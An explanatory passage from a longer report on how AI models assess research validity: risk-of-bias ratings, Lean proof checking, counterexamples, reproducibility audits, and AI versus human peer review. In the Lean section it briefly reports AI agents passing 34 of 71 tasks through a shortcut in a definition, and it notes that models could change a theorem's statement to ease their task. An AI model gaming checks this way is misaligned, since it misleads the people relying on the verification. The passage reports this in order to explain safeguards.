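Patients in the original walking study chose whether to join, so rating it would require ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies. Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT with this tool on 171 such studies. They kept only the domain ratings on which two independent human teams had agreed, so human inconsistency is less likely to explain disagreement here than in the RoB 2 tests. They also scored a model only where its two runs had given the same rating. Gemini still matched just 40% of the overall human ratings, and GPT 23%. Claude repeated its own rating in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the domain, but its agreement with the human ratings ranged from 14% to 69%.

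Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, used a different form to rate 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The human consensus was "low" risk for 924 of 1,007 ratings. Two people agreed on 81% of the ratings, but their kappa was 0.14. GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, matched the consensus exactly in 64.5% of cases, while a program that always answered "low" would have matched 92%. However, GPT-5-mini placed 15 of the 25 ratings that people put at "probably high" on the high side, and the always-"low" program would have placed none there.

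In many of the other mismatches, the model gave a rating of "probably low" where people had chosen "low", a difference that would seldom change a review's conclusion. Human reviewers had already picked out the relevant passages, an advantage the model would not have in ordinary use.

### Noticing what a report leaves out

Models are much better at recognising information that a study reports than at noticing what it leaves out. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 150 trial reports, using 37 CONSORT items. Pairs of methodologists had classified each item as adequately reported, inadequately reported or not applicable. Leading models had an F1 of about 0.88 for adequately reported items. For inadequately reported items, which are the ones reviewers mainly need a checker to find, the best F1 was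 0.385.

The most common error was to classify an unreported item as not applicable. For example, a model would give this label to the item on changes to the trial's methods because the article mentioned no changes. The answer key counts that omission as a reporting failure. The model's answer is partly defensible, since the methods may never have changed, but a reader cannot tell from the article whether they did.

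Models also often made a less defensible error, which was to accept a description of how researchers had generated the random sequence as evidence that they had concealed it. A model that did this with the walking trial would answer "yes" to the second question and rate the randomisation as low risk. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and they did not receive the information in figures and tables.

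### Scores for whole articles

Universities and governments also rate research in bulk to decide on jobs or funding. The UK's Research Excellence Framework scores more than 100,000 journal articles individually. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, reports that in most fields, models' quality scores correlate with expert judgments more strongly than citation-based indicators do. The model typically receives an article's title and abstract, along with a description of the quality levels, and predicts the level an expert would choose.

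Such a score cannot establish validity, because the experts' ratings usually combine rigour with originality and significance, and an abstract seldom has enough detail to judge the methods.

A correlation across many articles is also weak evidence about any one of them. If model and expert scores had a correlation of 0.5 and both followed a bell curve, the model would put two randomly chosen articles in the same order as the experts only two times in three. Its typical error for a single article would be 87% as large as if it had given every article the average score. Independent errors largely cancel in an average over 100 articles, so the same scores could help to compare departments. Errors shared across articles would not cancel, and Thelwall notes that ChatGPT gives some fields substantially higher scores than others.

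The scores also need rescaling before they can be compared with experts' scores, because a model can rank articles well while rating nearly all of them too high. Someone who pastes one candidate's article into a chatbot has no other scores to use for rescaling. Thelwall therefore considers the models more of a threat than a benefit for appointment and promotion decisions until a system can produce properly scaled scores.

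## When can validity be checked by computation?

For some claims, a calculation can replace the judgment of a model or a person. A program can check a formal proof, test an explicit counterexample, recompute a statistic from the numbers in a paper, or re-run its code. The result doesn't depend on how reliable the model that proposed the proof or raised the objection is. Such a check can cover a whole mathematical argument, from assumptions to conclusion, but in an empirical study it can cover only the steps after the data have been recorded in a file.

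### A Lean check, step by step

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, in November 2026, and that OpenAI released one later the same day. The conjecture compares two functions of a square table of numbers. If the table has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more products, but the two functions still differ only in their plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the best known method for the permanent of an n × n table takes about 2ⁿ steps.

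The theorem rules out a fast method for computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3), where c is a positive constant. This exponent keeps rising as n grows, so the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker.

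Both proofs come with a version in the proof assistant Lean. Checking such a version has three parts.

**The formal statement.** Someone writes the theorem as code and defines every term that Lean's library lacks. For VP ≠ VNP, the code has to define an algebraic circuit. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that this is a sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results as often as needed. The code also has to specify how to measure a circuit's size and which number systems the theorem covers. Lean accepts any well-formed statement at this stage, even a false one. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives code that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which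 counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A person or model writes a proof of the statement as code, and Lean expands it into elementary logical steps. This can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory compiling it, so he used one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In Lean, a program called the kernel checks each elementary step of a proof against the rules of logic. People have to trust only the kernel, which its designers kept small enough to audit. A proof can still compile with a gap if it uses a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for this reason. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, which exposes the placeholder.

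*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents a check of this kind on another AI-assisted proof. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and other, independently written kernels accepted every file. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug, and the other kernels guard against that risk.

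Aaronson considers the Lean versions of the VP ≠ VNP proofs stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally require. Lean checks that each step follows from the last, so a referee no longer has to.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger problem than bugs in Lean.

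Some mistakes in a formal statement can be detected because they make the statement false, so no proof of it can pass the kernel. For example, a statement that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would be false. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding is the same as subtracting, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

A mistake that makes the theorem weaker is more dangerous. If the definition of a circuit accidentally banned the reuse of earlier results, the theorem would cover only a more limited kind of computation, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. A theorem's conditions can even be impossible to meet, which makes it true but empty. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formal result in kinetic theory that held only because one class of functions in it contained nothing but the zero function. Lean accepted it, and human reviewers caught the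 mistake. One group of AI agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition. Lean's list of assumptions does not show such shortcuts.

Lean's Comparator tool prevents some of this. One file fixes the theorem's statement, another contains the proposed proof, and the tool checks that the proof establishes that statement and uses only permitted axioms. A model then cannot change the statement to make its task easier. This also lets researchers use Lean to score AI systems without relying on a grader's opinion of the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 open problems to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the others solved none.

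Someone still has to get the formal statement right. It is usually much shorter than the proof but can still be long. According to Buzzard, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom's formal theorem on the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

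A Lean file may also prove something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper.

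*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because over half of all the papers lacked code, and three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean does not check the argument in the written paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. They also show that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. This is a worst-case result and does not show how often translations go wrong. A mismatch does not refute the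 theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But mathematicians who borrow a method from the written paper may be relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

Lean also does not distinguish deep theorems from trivial ones. Fortnow calls VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in computational complexity, largely because it is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96% after the result. Both are expert opinions about what the theorem means for other problems, which a proof checker does not assess.

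### Counterexamples

A counterexample can be very hard to find but take only minutes to check. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that turns (u, v) into (u − v², v) undoes it.

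In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X, according to Monash Lens in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Alpöge had found it with the model Claude Fable 5. To check it, a reader calculates nine derivatives, confirms that the determinant of the matrix they form is constant, and then confirms that two different inputs give the same output, so no map can recover the input. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* prints the formulas and a few lines of code that check them. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in another proof assistant, Isabelle, on the day of the announcement.

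In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Its formulas contain a term of degree seven, and three polynomials of that degree in three variables have up to 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to search.

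Counterexamples are also useful for reviewing papers. If a theorem fails in one case, its proof must contain an error or rest on a false assumption, even if nobody has found the flaw. An editor can check the case without trusting the model that proposed it.

A search that finds no counterexample does not show that a proof is valid, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof. A counterexample, when one is found, may expose only a careless omission in the theorem's statement. For example, Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's theorem becomes correct if one adds the word "positive".

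### Recomputing statistics and re-running code

Empirical papers contain numbers that must be consistent with each other. If 20 patients rate their pain in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. A reader can also recompute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. A t statistic of 2.10 with 38 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.04, so a paper that reports 0.004 contains a mistake. The calculation does not show which number is wrong, or whether the cause was a typing error.

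Re-running the authors' code on their data tests much more of the analysis, but the code or data is often missing. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

An agent can find some of these problems by reading the code without running it. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,149 machine learning papers whose users had reported problems on GitHub, a website where researchers share code. The 7,553 reports described problems such as a missing file or a setting that differed from the paper. Agents received each paper and its code, but not the reports, and listed the problems they expected a user to meet. Another model compared the first ten items on each list with the reports.

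For the 280 papers from the ICLR 2026 conference, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, gave these results:

| | Same problem | Same or related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one report matched | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Individual reports matched | 25.4% | 58.1% |

The 89.7% is a generous measure, because it includes papers where the agent only came close to identifying one of the problems. A related match might name the right part of the code but the wrong fault. GPT-5.5 also served as the judge, and may have rated its own findings too favourably.

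The low false-positive rate of 3.5% measures only how often the agent still flagged a reported problem after the authors had fixed it in the code. It does not cover other false alarms, and every paper in the collection had at least one real problem. However, the researchers also examined 89 top-ranked findings that matched no report and found concrete evidence in the files for all of them, so users had probably just not reported those problems.

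The agents had more trouble with code that runs normally but gives a wrong number. These errors matter most for a paper's conclusion, and finding them often requires running the code and comparing its output with the paper.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, ran code for 36 papers that a conference had accepted. The papers' authors first filled in a checklist that said which results their code should reproduce, how to run it and how long it would take. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 tables and figures. Human reviewers decided which of the agent's concerns to send to the authors.

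| | Authors had to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Code produced no output | 17 | 68 | 85 |

Most failed runs therefore did not indicate a fault the authors had to fix. About half of the 133 results would have taken too much time or computing power to reproduce in full, and some authors had explained in advance that they could share only part of their data. In the three successful runs that needed action, the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

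The 20 concerns involved ten papers, and nine of the concerns came from a single paper with missing code. All ten teams updated their code, two also revised their manuscripts, and the reviewers eventually closed every concern. For six concerns, the agent had recommended closure after confirming that the authors had supplied the missing code, without reproducing the result. The agent had also reported one calculation as missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the authors' files.

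The checklist saved work but could also cause the agent to miss an error. In three repeat audits, the agent followed a checklist that called for a table built from saved results, and it looked no further. In an audit without the checklist, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper. The table matched the paper in both cases because the mistake was made before the results were saved. An author who wanted to hide a problem could write such a checklist, so the agent should ignore the authors' directions in a few audits.

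### What a successful run leaves open

Re-running code tests reproducibility, which is whether the same data and analysis give the same result. The walking study would pass. Of the 400 patients who joined the group, 20 had a second heart attack, compared with 60 of the 600 who did not join. A rerun would return 5% and 10%, with a p-value of about 0.004. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper reports it correctly. But the study's design is flawed because patients chose whether to join, and a rerun would not detect this because the code only analyzes the groups that resulted from that choice.

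Rerunning the code cannot detect poor measurement either. Suppose the researchers counted only heart attacks treated at their own hospital, and many of the walkers were holidaymakers who soon went home. Any heart attacks they had after that would be missing from the file, and the code would give the same misleading total every time.

Invented data also pass, because the program would process 1,000 fictional patients like real ones. Software can look for traces that some fabrications leave, such as impossible averages or repeated rows, but a careful forger can avoid leaving them.

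Checking the design, the measurements and the authenticity of the data requires evidence from outside the file. An investigator could ask the hospital how patients joined the group, search other hospitals' records for heart attacks, and compare a sample of rows with the original patient notes. An agent could help with the comparison, but someone authorized to open confidential records would first have to provide them.

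## How do AI reviews compare with those of expert reviewers?

Rerunning a study's code cannot show that patients chose their own group, so journals rely on referees to notice such flaws. A referee's report may contain ten or more comments of very different value, and there is no answer key for most of them, so researchers compare AI and human reviews by asking people or other models which comments or reviews are better. The results depend heavily on who judges and which human reviews the AI reviews are compared with.

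### Criticisms rated one at a time

In the most detailed comparison, by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from AI agents built on three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). Each agent could open the manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code, search the web except for the publisher's sites, and make up to five criticisms per paper.

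Two criticisms of the same paper, which presents a faster way to simulate the motion of molecules, illustrate the difference. A human referee, drawing on knowledge of what others in the field use, wanted a comparison with an established method, Car–Parrinello molecular dynamics (CPMD), and added that at least "mentioning CPMD in the main text would be less misleading". An AI reviewer followed the paper's central calculation from the text into the code and objected that "the generalized eigenproblem is not made numerically robust", meaning that the calculation can fail when the stored molecular shapes become too similar. It supported this with a sentence from the paper, a few lines of the authors' code and a warning from the software's documentation.

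The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those with at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

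| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure (p = 0.009), and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. But all three models made more incorrect points. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the best human's.

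A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good, but the top-rated human reviewers made more good criticisms in total. Human reviews had no limit on the number of criticisms and averaged 8.8, while AI reviews averaged 4.2. Across the study, 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans met all three standards, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. An author would have received about twice as many valuable points from the top-rated reviewer as from GPT-5.2, along with many more minor ones.

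The limit of five criticisms may also have raised the models' percentages by encouraging them to leave out weak points. A later test suggests that this effect is small. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to fifteen, GPT-5.4 made twice as many criticisms per paper, and the share that met all three standards stayed at about 95%. However, an AI judge graded that test. The models did better on evidence partly because their instructions required a quotation for every claim.

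Finally, the scientists compared whole reviews, and considered GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's for 48.6% of papers and at least as good as the worst human's for 73.4%. They considered the other two models' reviews at least as good as the best human's for just over 30% of papers. These judgments were almost certainly not blind, because the AI reviews had a fixed layout of claim, quotation and comment that made them easy to recognise.

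### What AI reviewers have in common

Kim and colleagues treated two criticisms as matching if they made the same complaint about the same part of a paper. About 21% of the possible pairs matched when both reviewers were models, and about 3% when both were human. Part of this gap is due to review length. Two AI reviews with four points each form 16 pairs, so a 21% rate gives about three matches. Two human reviews with nine points each form 81 pairs, so a 3% rate gives two or three. The number of shared points is similar, but they make up most of the short AI review and only about a quarter of the long human one.

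Three AI reviewers who raise the same objection give an editor less than three independent opinions. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human referees had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. Replacing just one referee with an AI reviewer reduces the variety of criticism much less, since a single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given referee's points and a second human raised 26%. The AI reviewers also made criticisms that no human had raised. These were 26% of their total, and 82% of them were correct. For these figures, GPT-5.4 judged which criticisms matched, and it agreed with people on 93% of 164 test pairs.

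The scientists also commented on what the AI reviewers did badly, and Kim and colleagues sorted these comments into 16 recurring weaknesses that they did not see in the human reviews. The most common was ignorance of a field's normal practice, which accounted for 54 of the 260 comments. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that an outsider would need to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but explained that CERN keeps them internal and does not expect authors to publish them. The criticism is unhelpful to the authors, who followed the rules of their field, but a reader outside CERN still cannot check the analysis.

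Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37 comments, the AI reviewer had claimed that something in the paper was missing. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction and gives its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to agents losing details when they summarise material that is too long for them to hold.

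Scientists most often praised the models for work that takes time and care, namely checking statistics and methods (45 of 132 comments) and reading the authors' code (28). In a quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 found that the main formula and the published algorithm did not clearly describe the same calculation. The scientist who rated this point was impressed and admitted that they do not regularly read code when reviewing, because it takes too long.

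### Whole reviews side by side

King and Worthington (2026) found much larger margins in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high in quality. The human reviews were therefore probably better than those most journals receive.

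In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, first with only the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, then with a purpose-written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, sources and communication. Because models can favour whichever text they read first, GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

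King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area. With web search, it won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and in the other two GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one figure in the paper seems to show 134 wins out of 134, but this discrepancy is too small to affect the result. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which, and they chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 cases.

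A separate audit compared the claims in the human reviews with those in the AI reviews written without web search. It found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%), according to EconoTimes. King and Worthington also found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but two differences between the studies account for much of the conflict. Kim and colleagues used the best of up to three referees per paper for that comparison, whereas the audit's 15.9% error rate covers all the human reviewers and lies between the rates for Kim's best and worst humans (8% and 21%). The audit also counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so it could miss misjudgments of a field's normal practice, the most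 common weakness in Kim's study. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested and may make fewer mistakes.

A smaller test at a cardiology journal also favoured AI. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini write new reviews of 40 manuscripts that already had 77 referee reports between them. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in a single template to hide their origin, and two editors scored them on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4, with the largest gaps in precision and balance. The paper's text reports a significant AI advantage on five of the seven qualities, but six in its table meet its own threshold for significance.

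Some of these qualities, such as politeness and a clear recommendation, have little to do with finding problems in a study. Precision, which covers how specific and accurate the criticism is, matters more. But each quality had only three possible scores, and Zancanaro and colleagues did not measure how closely the two editors agreed.

### What authors and referees thought

The largest trial took place at the AAAI conference, which added one AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers in the main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could test calculations with a Python interpreter and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims,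 and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Every AI review was labelled as AI-generated, and none contained a score or a recommendation.

Authors and members of the programme committee returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They marked their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to +2. These are the differences between the average answers for AI and human reviews that Biswas and colleagues report:

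| Statement about the review | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Contains technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

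Respondents thus thought that AI reviews found more errors than human reviews but also made more. This fits the expert ratings in Kim's study better than it fits King and Worthington's audit. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

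Although the survey is large, authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors favoured AI reviews more than the committee did, perhaps because they resented human reviewers for low scores, which the AI reviews did not give. Resentment over rejection is unlikely to fully explain this preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

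Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. Results for "AI review" can therefore depend heavily on the procedure around the model. The system did worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 45%. Its significance stage had caught 53% of these, so the system dropped some when it compiled the final review.

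*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026), a survey in *EMBO Reports*, reported less favourable results for AI. The researchers sent AI reviews to biologists whose manuscripts had already received human reviews through Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints. In 109 responses, the biologists rated the human reviews higher for insight, detail, evidence and other qualities. AI was about level only on clarity and politeness. Each AI review was compared with the combined comments of about three referees, which is a harder test than the one at AAAI. The biologists knew which reviews came from AI, and the AI tool was version 1.0 of a product called qed. Two of the researchers founded the company that makes qed and the third runs Review Commons, so the team had interests in both the AI and the human reviews.

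Human reviewers also did better at the journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington, Rajakumar and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles and found that the human reports raised more detailed and varied points.

The surveys and journal comparisons used different AI systems, so they cannot show whether some fields suit AI reviewers better than others. Authors rated AAAI's multi-stage system well, whereas qed 1.0 and ChatGPT did worse when compared with human reports. The results also depend on the criteria. An AI review can score highly at the cardiology journal by being balanced and specific, but counting distinct points, as in the *BMJ Open* comparison, favours several referees with different backgrounds.

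### Who can judge a review?

King and Worthington used a judge model from a different company so that no model would grade its own developer's work. Heng Li doubts that this is enough, because models make similar judgments. In Kim's study, AI reviewers from three different companies often raised the same points, which supports this objection. A judge that would have raised those points may also rate them as the most important.

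King and Worthington tested whether GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews for their writing style or greater length. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, in a separate check, compared only reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage both times. These checks are valuable because style alone can change a model's verdict. But rewriting a review doesn't change its points, so it can't rule out a preference for the points a model would make.

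Kim and colleagues directly compared AI and human judges. On their benchmark of 78 papers, an AI judge rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, whereas the scientists in the main study had put the figure at 60%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures were 53% and 50%. The AI judge's figure exceeded the scientists' by much more for GPT-5.2 than for Gemini, so relying on an AI judge could change how the models rank. The benchmark does not include a similar figure for human reviewers, so it cannot show whether the judge also favours AI reviewers over people.

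The former editors could not have shared a model's preferences, but they had not read the manuscripts. Li argues that they could not judge the scientific depth of a review without reading the paper as closely as its authors or referees. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further objections: the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, a model had drawn up the areas of comparison, and almost all the papers were quantitative. Erz still credits King and Worthington with careful work and many robustness checks.

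One of those checks partly addresses the missing manuscripts. According to Dolan, GPT-5.5 judged the pairs again with the full papers and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134, but this again relies on an AI judge. The best evidence from people who knew the papers comes from Kim's scientists, who compared whole reviews and rated GPT-5.2 equal to or better than the top human reviewer for about half of the papers. The editors' 26 out of 30 (87%) is much higher. A newer model and different subjects may explain some of the gap, as may Kim's use of the best of up to three human reviewers for comparison. Still, the gap is a reason to think that AI reviews impress people less once they have studied the paper.

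King and Worthington also had a possible conflict of interest because they helped to create and run rapidPeer, a service built on human reviews. Their result reflects poorly on that service, so the conflict is unlikely to have inflated the AI's margin.

The last objection has no good reply yet. At most journals, authors must answer every comment before the editor decides, and Li points out that no study has followed AI reviews through this process. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers. AAAI did not require authors to answer the AI review point by point. A randomised trial at another conference tested a different use, AI feedback for human reviewers. Li once saw an AI review with more than 30 points. An author who had to answer every point might rate such a review much lower than an author who could ignore most of them.

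Li concludes that authors and referees generally rate AI reviews as worse than human ones. The *EMBO Reports* survey fits that conclusion, but the AAAI survey does not, since its respondents preferred AI reviews on six of nine criteria. That preference might well reverse if authors had to reply to the reviews, though a cap on review length would reduce the burden of replying. In Kim's study, which limited each review to five points, most of the criticisms were worth answering.

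### A useful review and a correct verdict

These comparisons mostly measure whether a review contains useful criticism. Judging validity also requires deciding whether a flaw undermines the study's conclusion. Two reviewers of the walking study might both point out that the patients chose whether to join. One asks the authors to mention this as a limitation and recommends minor revision. The other says the study cannot support its conclusion and recommends rejection unless the authors withdraw the claim. Scientists could give both criticisms full marks for correctness, significance and evidence, although only the second reviewer recognised that the flaw is fatal.

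Models can write good comments and still give verdicts that differ greatly from those of referees. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. Gemini recommended only minor revisions for two thirds of the manuscripts. The models in Hamroun's test were, if anything, too harsh, recommending major revision or rejection in three quarters of their reviews of articles from leading journals.

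At the cardiology journal, AI verdicts were much closer to human ones. Zancanaro and colleagues counted every recommendation except rejection as support for publication. By this measure, the AI reviews agreed with the editor's final decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and the majority of human referees agreed with it on 23 of 32 (71.9%). Half of the manuscripts had been accepted, so random guesses would agree with about 50% of the decisions. The referees had an advantage because the editor had presumably read their reports before deciding. The AI and human reviewers agreed with each other in 87% of comparisons, more often than either agreed with the editor.

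The editor's decision is a poor measure of validity. All 40 manuscripts were eventually published, including the 20 that this journal rejected. A journal may reject a sound study because it is unoriginal or unsuitable for its readers, and another journal may accept a flawed one.

Neither the AAAI trial nor King and Worthington's test compared AI verdicts with those of expert reviewers. AAAI's system gave no recommendations, and only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author improve the draft rather than concentrate on whether it meets a journal's standard. Turner therefore reads King and Worthington's result as evidence that AI can help authors improve papers, and treats deciding what to publish as a separate job.

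Ratings of individual criticisms also don't account for problems the reviewer missed. In Kim's main comparison, a reviewer of the walking study who made five correct, significant and well-supported points about the statistics would have scored 100%, even if they hadn't noticed that the patients had chosen their own group.

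## What does a model's stated confidence tell us?

An editor who receives a review with ten criticisms has to decide which to check. A probability attached to each would help. If nine in ten of the criticisms marked 90% are right, the editor can start with those marked 50%.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its judgments are right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) defines it to mean that, of the predictions made with confidence p, roughly a fraction p should be correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to correct judgments than to incorrect ones. The editor needs both, but a model can have one without the other.

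### Two scores and four judges

To calculate the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, researchers sort judgments into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of judgments in the bin) × |average confidence − share that prove right|

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which here is 1 if the claim proves right and 0 if it does not. It does not require grouping predictions into bins, and the organisers of the replication competition also used it.

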